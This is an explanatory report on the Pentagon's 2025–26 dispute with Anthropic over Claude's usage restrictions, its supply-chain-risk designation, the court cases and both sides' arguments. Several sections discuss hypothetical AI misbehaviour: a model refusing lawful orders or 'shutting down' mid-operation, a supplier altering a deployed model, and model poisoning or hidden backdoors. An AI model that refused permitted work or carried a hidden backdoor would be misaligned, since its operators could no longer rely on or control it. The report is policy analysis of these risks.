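# Commercial AI models on classified military networks: the dispute over suppliers' usage restrictions

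## How commercial AI models reached classified networks and why their terms of use came into dispute

Since late 2025 the US Department of Defense has sought commercial AI models for its classified computer networks on terms that permit every lawful use. AI companies usually prohibit some lawful uses of their products. Several large suppliers agreed to the department's terms. Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first on those networks, gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems and from contractors' work on them.

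The department also calls itself the Department of War, a name President Donald Trump adopted by executive order in September 2025. Changing the legal name would take an act of Congress. Official papers from 2026 mostly use the newer name, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, signs them as Secretary of War.

### Frontier models and classified networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The models in this dispute are large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and generate new text. With access to software tools, they can also carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Besides Claude, the best known are Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT.

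Most customers use commercial AI models over the internet. A classified network is a government network that holds secret information and is separate from the public internet, so the supplier has to provide a copy of the model that runs inside it. The Pentagon grades cloud systems into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency is responsible for these levels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deals with six top AI companies for classified work*. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified material, including "controlled" information that the government restricts even though it is not secret. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret and Level 7 covers highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A company can therefore serve millions of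 Pentagon staff at Level 5 without its model handling secret documents, and several of the early agreements went no further than Level 5.

Unclassified military networks are used mostly for administration, but the work on classified ones can include mission planning and weapons targeting, as Jeans and Seetharaman wrote in Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* (11 February 2026). The clearest public example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and supports targeting. Sources described its use to the BBC in October 2026, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Analysts use Maven to find and organise satellite imagery and drone footage. The data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential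 military targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs to pass up the chain of command.

### What a usage restriction is

A usage restriction is a limit that an AI supplier sets on what customers may do with its model. It can be a contract term, a trained refusal or a filter. Under a contract term, the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes, but the software may not prevent those uses. With a trained refusal, the model declines certain requests because the supplier trained it to, and it may do so even when the contract permits them. A filter is separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. The commercial version of Claude has all three kinds of restriction, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California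 in one of Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has some of the same protections, but its monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot intervene. The two exceptions were in the usage policy for defence customers, which the court called "a purely contractual limit".

### From first use to the January memorandum

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. They obtained it largely through contractors that had built it into their own products. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used Claude Gov through partners' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude was authorised for work at Impact Levels 4 and 5.

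Anthropic had already loosened its terms for these customers. The district court found that by January 2026 the policy for defence work had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The defence policy had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout, including while the department was granting the clearances.

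In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. The department did not specify which missions the work would support.

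The disagreement began that autumn, over a platform for unclassified work. The department was preparing GenAI.mil, a general AI service for its whole staff, and discussed putting Claude on it. It told Anthropic that the company would first have to remove every usage restriction and accept an all-lawful-use term, which would allow the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". (Officials and reporters also call this "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes".) Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two exceptions. For three months from 4 December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also acts as the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

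GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 without Claude. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, which was certified for Level 5, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Michael said that three million people would start using the tools and that the models would later move "to the higher classification levels" (DefenseScoop, 2025).

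On 9 January 2026, the department adopted as general policy the terms it had privately asked Anthropic to accept. In a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July, on the ground that suppliers' usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He also wanted all three million staff to have access to the leading American models "at all classification levels", and each new model to be in service within 30 days of its public release. These orders meant that any supplier hoping to keep selling to the Pentagon would soon face the same choice as Anthropic.

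### The February ultimatum

At a White House event on 10 February 2026, Michael told technology executives that the military aimed to have their models on both unclassified and classified networks, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Jeans and Seetharaman reported that the Pentagon wanted the tools without many of the companies' standard restrictions. An official who requested anonymity confirmed that the department was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels", but Reuters could not establish how or when it would do so.

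According to the same report, Anthropic was the only supplier whose models were available in classified settings, through third parties, and its usage policies still bound the government there. OpenAI had reached an agreement that week to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. It dropped many of its usual restrictions but kept some guardrails, and said that anything beyond unclassified use would need a new or modified agreement. Google and xAI had made similar deals earlier. Anthropic's position began to weaken within weeks, when xAI became the second company approved for classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

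Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. One of them, Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, gave the public account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute in court. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. By her account, he did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure.

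Hegseth closed by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the department would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he warned, he might turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to military systems and the second treated it as indispensable to the military. The district court later counted this contradiction against the government.

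Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the department, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he concluded that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it was requesting.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months while it brought in replacements.

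Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the U.S. military used the model in the war even though its leaders had just ordered it removed.

### Designation and replacement

Hegseth made the formal designation, dated 3 March 2026, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law usually called Section 3252. Anthropic received his letter the next day. The designation's legal effect was narrower than his post on X. It barred Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems but did not bar contractors from all dealings with the company. The department also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Negotiations had not quite stopped by the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment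 "I think we are very close here". Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation on 5 March, with immediate effect.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then gave military leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, in a memorandum that the court dates to 5 March and CBS News to 6 March. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same period to stop using the products in defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Although xAI had been approved, CBS News found that Anthropic was still the only AI company with models deployed on the classified systems. Anthropic sued on 9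 March, filing one case in California and another in Washington.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with replacement suppliers for its classified networks: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists these seven, and a later version of the Department of War's official release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, adds Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and provide for "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not included, and Michael said that day that it remained a supply-chain risk. However, he called Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced cyber capabilities, a "separate national security moment". Other parts of the government were already working with Anthropic on that model.

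The unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, added models more slowly. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there only at the end of August. OpenAI had agreed to take part more than six months earlier.

The military had not finished removing Claude when the six months that Trump and Hegseth had allowed ran out. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers. He said the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that decision.

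On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", but exactly when it stopped is less certain. Several people familiar with the matter, including former defence officials and contractors, said that the department had still been using Claude a week earlier for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. They also named Maven as one of the main routes by which staff used it. Their account seems to conflict with Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved months before, although the sources, as reported, did not say that the last week's use ran through Maven. Most of them spoke anonymously, and Michael had an interest in showing that the replacement had gone smoothly. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models "are not just plug and play", and found the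 delay unsurprising because Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven.

Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not say whether the department still used it for anything else, which left some doubt even about the October statement.

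## The Pentagon's case that restrictions impede combat operations

The Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, which gave officials until 8 July to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, contains only one sentence of argument against suppliers' usage policies. Hegseth wrote that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He did not define "lawful" or give an example of a restriction that had hampered a mission.

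A second order in the same paragraph bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. The Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion in choosing models. The two orders address different problems, since a supplier could agree to the all-lawful-use term and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests.

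Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth explained the hurry by describing military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the training that makes a model follow human intentions.) He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. One of seven flagship projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.) A restriction that causes little trouble in an office tool could matter a great deal in battle management.

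### The argument and its premises

Officials made their case in negotiations, speeches, podcasts and court papers, and most of it comes from Emil Michael, who took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and began reading the contracts he had inherited. In early March 2026 he told a technology conference in Washington that agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America contained dozens of restrictions, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. One, he said, barred users from planning an operation that might lead to "kinetics", meaning explosions. If an operator broke the terms, he said, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". He did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the classified systems when he reviewed the contracts.

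Pentagon officials argue that commanders need tools that carry out any lawful order at once. They say a supplier's restriction can make a tool fail on some of those orders, and in combat there may be no time to fix the failure. They also consider such restrictions unnecessary, because the law and the chain of command already govern what the military may do, and they object to companies adding their own limits because companies are not accountable to voters. They conclude that the department should buy only from suppliers that accept all lawful uses.

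On the All-In podcast, Michael described his fear that an AI model could suddenly fail during an operation (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). After the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, he learned that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in it. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. Michael began to wonder about the next such raid: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He took the question to Hegseth, and it became what he called a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership.

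A senior official said that the Pentagon has to obey every US law regardless of a supplier's policy, and that it "has only given out lawful orders" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Michael told the Washington conference that no company would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Breaking Defense reported that he called such limits undemocratic.

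Two of the premises are questions of fact. Test results, refusal records and mission reports could show whether a restriction makes a model fail on lawful tasks, how often, and how long recovery takes. Lawyers can check how far existing law covers the two uses that Anthropic excluded. Whether a company may add its own limits is a question of political authority, which no test can settle. The need for instant obedience is also partly a matter of judgement. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that a human remains in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons, so the department itself does not want every lawful order to go straight to a machine. Officials see that delay as different because the department chose it and can be held accountable for it.

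Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). That financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support beyond his own accounts.

### The missile question

The best-known example in the dispute is a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. According to Albergotti, who first reported the exchange, Michael asked Amodei in early December 2025 whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for American soil, given its ban on using its models in autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack.

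A Washington Post report, republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), differs on the type of missile and the month. It cites a defence official who said the scenario involved an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. The official summarised Amodei's answer as being that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Michael later gave the reply as "Call us when it happens", in an interview quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*.

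Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every draft of its proposed contract language would have let its models support missile defence. Michael described a negotiating meeting on 4 December in a sworn declaration of 24 March, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites. He said Anthropic's leaders told the meeting that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. His declaration supports the December date but does not establish what Amodei answered about missiles.

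Michael has also described a different outcome. On the All-In podcast in March, he said that when he raised the hypersonic missile scenario, Anthropic replied, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes the remark. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic first suggested a phone call and then offered a written exception. But in that case, the two sides no longer disagreed about missile defence when Hegseth issued his ultimatum in February.

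Michael also rejected such an exception because, as he told Amodei in an email quoted by The Next Web, the military made "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. An exception for missile defence depends on that distinction, and somebody would have to apply it to each new system. Michael told the podcast that when he then asked about a drone swarm, Anthropic offered another exception. He said he couldn't "predict for the next 20 years" what the military would use AI for. The official who spoke to Albergotti similarly said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

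This is a better argument than the missile story because it does not depend on what Amodei said in a meeting, but much of the claimed harm lies in the future. On 26 February Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or conducting mass domestic surveillance. Eight days later Michael said on the podcast that he needed a partner to "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real". If Parnell was describing present plans and Michael later ones, the statements are compatible, and the exception for autonomous warfare prevented little that the department wanted to do at once. The surveillance exception may have had a more immediate effect, since Michael complained that Anthropic did not want the department to "bulk-collect public information on people" with its system.

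### Refusal, permission and withdrawal

A restriction could interfere with an operation in three ways. The model might refuse a request, the user might have to ask the supplier for permission, or the supplier might withdraw or alter the service. Officials often speak of a restriction "stopping" a model, which doesn't distinguish between the three. Each would have different effects during a missile attack and need a different remedy.

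Michael's most detailed attack scenario concerns Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence programme, which aims to put US weapons in space. In it, a Chinese hypersonic missile is approaching and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. A human operator may be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, so an autonomous system identifies the missile and fires. Michael considers this low-risk because the interception happens in space and the target is an incoming weapon. The scenario is relevant to the dispute over suppliers' restrictions if a commercial AI model identifies the missile.

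The model might refuse to choose a target from the tracking data because its training leads it to treat the instruction as a request to kill without human approval, or a filter might block its answer. Nobody at the supplier would have made a decision about this attack, and perhaps nobody there would know of it. The weapon would receive no target, and the crew would have to notice and then reword the instruction or take over by hand before the 90 seconds ran out. An all-lawful-use term would not prevent this, because it would not change the model's training. The department would have to discover the refusal in testing and have the supplier remove it, or use different software for the job.

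In the permission case, the model would carry out the task, but the contract forbids it. An officer has to call the company and reach someone who understands the request and has the authority to grant it, and the missile arrives before that happens. The officials' story about Amodei describes this kind of failure, which is the kind that an all-lawful-use term fixes.

Breaching a supplier's restrictions may not stop the software from working. The limits in Anthropic's defence policy were contractual, and the district court found that the company could not enforce them technologically. A commander who ignored them would still have had a working model, though a contract dispute would have followed. Michael warned that a breach might make the model "just stop", but that would require a link between contract and software that the court did not find in Claude Gov. His complaint about planning is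 harder to dismiss. A military that honours its contracts cannot design a missile defence that depends on breaking one, so it would leave the forbidden use out of the system. But such planning takes months, which gives the two sides time to write an exception, except for uses that nobody foresaw.

To switch off or change a model during the attack, the supplier would need access to it on the classified network, or a mechanism hidden inside it beforehand. The Pentagon has argued that Anthropic might withdraw its model at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael has also raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it deliberately produced false output or ignored instructions. In the missile case this would be worse than a refusal, because the model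 might fail to identify the real missile and the crew would have no warning that anything was wrong.

In May, Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, suggested to the federal appeals court in Washington that the software might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. The California court later found the company's evidence on that point unrebutted.

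A supplier can also withdraw openly, by ending a contract or declining to provide its next model. The missile crew would then have months to plan and carry out a replacement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

### Michael's memorandum of 2 March

Michael set out the case for excluding Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the exclusion online. The district court, which quotes parts of the memorandum, found that it was the government's entire rationale.

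Michael's technical argument was that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the department would be operating a "black box", a system whose inner workings its users cannot inspect, and that a "hostile party" would control it and it might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

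All of these are fears that a supplier might alter or withdraw its model. They do not show that a model would refuse a lawful order because of an openly stated restriction, or that a commander would lose time asking permission. The government has since backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and it concedes that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

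Michael then described how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into a threat to national security. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also said the company had grown hostile in the press and its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. The first two complaints bear directly on how restrictions affect a mission, while the others concern whether the department could trust the company.

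The approval role would be a serious matter because it would put a private company between a commander and an order. In his declaration, however, Michael traced the phrase to the 4 December remark about calling for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Anthropic said in an early March statement that no private company should take part in such decisions and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". On this evidence, the approval role was Michael's description of the permission problem, based on an exchange whose content the two sides dispute.

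### The charge of a veto

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the country's elected commander-in-chief, not "unelected tech executives", should determine what the armed forces do. Swingle made a milder version of the accusation in court, saying that the company was in effect demanding "an operational veto".

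Whether the two exceptions amount to a veto depends on what else the military can use. If Claude is the only model on the classified network, Anthropic's refusal may take away the capability itself, but if another model can do the task, the operation goes ahead without Claude. Hegseth's charge was therefore most plausible while the department had no substitute, although three days before making it he had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

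The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a more careful version of this argument. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected to leaving operational control to "a private permission structure". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot reasonably become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The power to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even when the supplier does not intend sabotage.

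That last point avoids the main weakness of Michael's memorandum because it does not require a hostile supplier. An honest company that followed its contract exactly could still leave a gap in an operation. The appeals court majority found the concern reasonable in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas was describing a possibility, and its likelihood is still an open question.

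In the appeals case, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while the institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeal to voters also supports leaving the rules to Congress, which neither side controls. An act of Congress would be more democratically accountable than either a supplier's policy or a clause that Hegseth ordered by memorandum. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* argues that a company worried about mass surveillance should take the matter to Congress instead of into a contract dispute. The legal publication Lawfare, which Albergotti cites, also wanted Congress to set the rules, but it objected to a defence secretary and a chief executive haggling over them at all.

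### Limits on other military equipment

Armed forces already accept some limits from their suppliers. Aircraft makers specify maximum speeds and loads, and the flight-control software in many modern fighters stops the pilot from exceeding some of these limits. In Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal*, Albergotti viewed the limit on autonomous weapons in the same way, calling it "more of a user manual issue than a policy" and comparing it with the sale of fighters.

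The comparison holds as long as the limit describes what the product can safely do. Anthropic said it excluded lethal autonomous warfare because it believed Claude could not yet do the job reliably, which is a limit of this kind. A commander has good reason to want that information from the manufacturer.

Michael says the comparison fails when the supplier restricts the purpose. He recalled telling Anthropic, "You don't get to tell me where I could fly a plane to." The buyer of a plane from Boeing or Lockheed decides where it flies. His objection applies most clearly to the surveillance exception, which Anthropic defended partly on civil liberties grounds. The exception for autonomous warfare is harder to classify because its justification is technical, but it bans a use and lets the supplier decide when the technology is good enough. An aircraft commander can choose in an emergency to go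 beyond the manual and accept the danger, and officials want the same freedom with a model.

They also think the product is different, because a fighter has a fairly settled set of jobs, while a general-purpose model may acquire uses that neither party imagined when they signed the contract. This is why Michael thinks a list of exceptions will always be out of date. His argument is fair against a long list of prohibited uses, such as the one he says he found in the older contracts. It is weaker against two broad exceptions, which leave every other new use open, although the parties could still disagree about where "lethal autonomous warfare" begins.

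Michael's other distinction concerns the values that a supplier trains into its model. He said on the All-In podcast that Claude might have a "policy bias" derived from Anthropic's culture, its people and its "constitution", the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Semafor reported that he therefore did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, but did not object to Boeing using it for commercial jets. An aircraft part has no such bias. But every AI company shapes its model's behaviour in training, including those that accepted all lawful uses. If a bias could spoil a weapon's design, the department would need to test all of its suppliers' models for it.

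### Dependence on a single model

Michael was alarmed after the Venezuela raid partly because the department had become, as he told the podcast, "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". In May he said that the military had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be so again, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). He could not simply activate other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a great deal of work.

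By September he was calling the reliance on a single model "one of the mistakes", and he said it was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. He pointed out, Vincent reported, that the chosen model might have fallen behind its competitors and left soldiers with an inferior tool. The admission weakens the claim that a failure cannot be fixed in time. Time was short partly because the department had not prepared a substitute, and a server failure or a bankruptcy could have exposed the same gap as a usage restriction.

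Adding suppliers would not entirely solve the problem. In the missile attack, a second model helps only if it is already connected to the same system, has passed tests for the same task and can take over within seconds. In remarks to the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that Defense One carried, Oracle vice president Rand Waldron said different models would probably suit different work, such as writing code, managing supplies or targeting. A model the department uses for logistics would be a poor backup for missile defence. A second model also would not help if its supplier had imposed the same restriction, which is one reason Michael wanted all suppliers on "the same exact terms".

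With several models in place, the department could also have kept Claude for most of its work and used other suppliers' models for the two excluded purposes. Operators would then have had to know which model was allowed for each task, possibly during combat. Officials had already rejected that kind of arrangement when they refused to run tactical operations "by exception".

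## Anthropic's case for keeping two restrictions

Anthropic says it asked the Pentagon for very little. Its policy for defence customers already allowed work as sensitive as offensive cyber operations, and during the negotiations it offered to drop most of the remaining limits. It kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans mainly because Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with the decision to kill, and American law did not yet address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

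### What Anthropic allowed and what it excluded

In his public reply to Hegseth's ultimatum, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the military already used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He also called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy. Anthropic was therefore not objecting to war or to weapons as such.

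Anthropic also trained a version of Claude for these customers, Claude Gov, to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse to work with, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the Washington appeal. But it has never supplied a model to any customer without a usage policy. The Pentagon accepted one when it began using Claude Gov in March 2025 and, as far as Anthropic knows, raised no objection until that September. Anthropic's lawyers rely on this history to show that the Pentagon changed the terms. That is a fair point about who started the dispute, but a buyer who accepted a condition in one contract may still reject it in the next.

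The exact scope of the two exceptions is harder to determine because the public descriptions differ. According to a company declaration quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the court's first ruling in March, Anthropic accepted all lawful uses with "two critical exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Before the negotiations, broader restrictions in the defence policy had covered both uses. In his statement, Amodei instead wrote of "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", defining the latter as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

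These differences could change what the restrictions cover. Surveillance of Americans might include citizens living abroad, while domestic surveillance might include foreigners living in the United States. An interceptor that destroys an unmanned missile is arguably not "lethal", but it selects and engages a target. Anthropic said that all its drafts permitted missile defence, but someone reading only Amodei's definition could reasonably have wondered whether they did. Neither description sets the number of people an agency must watch before the surveillance counts as "mass".

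The negotiators spent much of the winter on such boundaries. On 15 February Amodei told Michael by email that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). The Next Web reported that Michael had called the company's guardrails "just not workable" and offered it "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

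The clause on acquiring and analysing data in bulk seems to have mattered most. According to Coinlive, Amodei wrote in an internal memo, which later leaked, that the Pentagon had asked near the end of the talks to delete it. He regarded the clause as a central safeguard against mass surveillance. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views, so it is not the best evidence of the Pentagon's motives. However, Michael's complaint about Anthropic's limits on bulk collection fits Amodei's account of this clause.

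### The maker's knowledge of how its model fails

Anthropic's first argument is that it should know more than a customer does about where Claude goes wrong, because it trains and tests the model. A large language model can behave in ways its trainers did not intend, and it can repeat mistakes in its training data. The danger grows when the model takes actions with little supervision. In a 15 January email to Michael, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He said that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

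The argument holds even if Claude is no worse than other software and rarely fails. An analyst can notice and correct an error in a summary, but nobody has that chance if the same model selects a target and fires without human approval. Anthropic's lawyers wrote that such an error could contribute to the deaths of American service members or civilians. On this view, the company can consistently support Claude's use in intelligence analysis and refuse its use in a fully autonomous weapon.

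Amodei added that, "without proper oversight", such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement that professional troops exercise every day. He said they needed guardrails "which don't exist today". Even a model that identified targets perfectly would not meet his conditions if nobody had settled how to supervise it.

He did not want the ban to last forever. Fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", he wrote, and Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make its systems more reliable, an offer he said the department had not accepted. But he did not specify in his statement what error rate or trial would be enough to end the ban, or who would judge the result. That weakens the reliability argument, because a technical limit with no stated threshold leaves the buyer dependent on the supplier's opinion. A joint research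 programme might have produced a threshold that both sides accepted.

Anthropic's own brief raises another difficulty. To rebut the charge that it could sabotage Claude, the company stressed that the government puts every model through "rigorous and multilayered testing" before deployment. If those tests are thorough, the department could presumably use them to decide whether Claude is fit for a particular weapon. Anthropic can answer that a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and that combat produces others. This is a good reason for caution, but the same limitation applies to Anthropic's own tests.

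In the May hearing, Bloomberg Government reported, appeals judges turned the reliability argument against Anthropic, suggesting that if Claude was an unpredictable "black box", the department had grounds to worry about it in any military system. Dunbar replied for Anthropic that a department dissatisfied with a model could choose not to buy it. Another answer is that Claude may be dependable enough for a task that a person checks but still unfit to fire a weapon alone.

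In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf asked whether using autonomous weapons might become a moral duty if they were one day less likely than human soldiers to attack civilians. He compared the choice with the move to self-driving cars. He had no strong view about that future, but he thought it should matter that today's language models still "hallucinate" (present false information as fact) and are much more likely than people to escalate to nuclear war. His argument supports a ban that could end if the technology improves, which is the kind Anthropic wanted.

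### Surveillance that the law may permit

Reliability was also part of Anthropic's case against mass surveillance. The company feared that Claude might retrieve far more information about Americans than its user intended, and so break civil liberties laws by accident. But the company's main objection would apply even if Claude made no mistakes, and a more capable model would make the problem worse.

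In his emails to Michael, Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that lawmakers had not planned for it when they wrote today's statutes. In his public statement, he explained that the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal little. Combining millions of them used to take a great deal of work, but AI can do it automatically and produce a comprehensive picture of any person's life. An agency could therefore watch much of the population without breaking the law, and an all-lawful-use term would not stop it.

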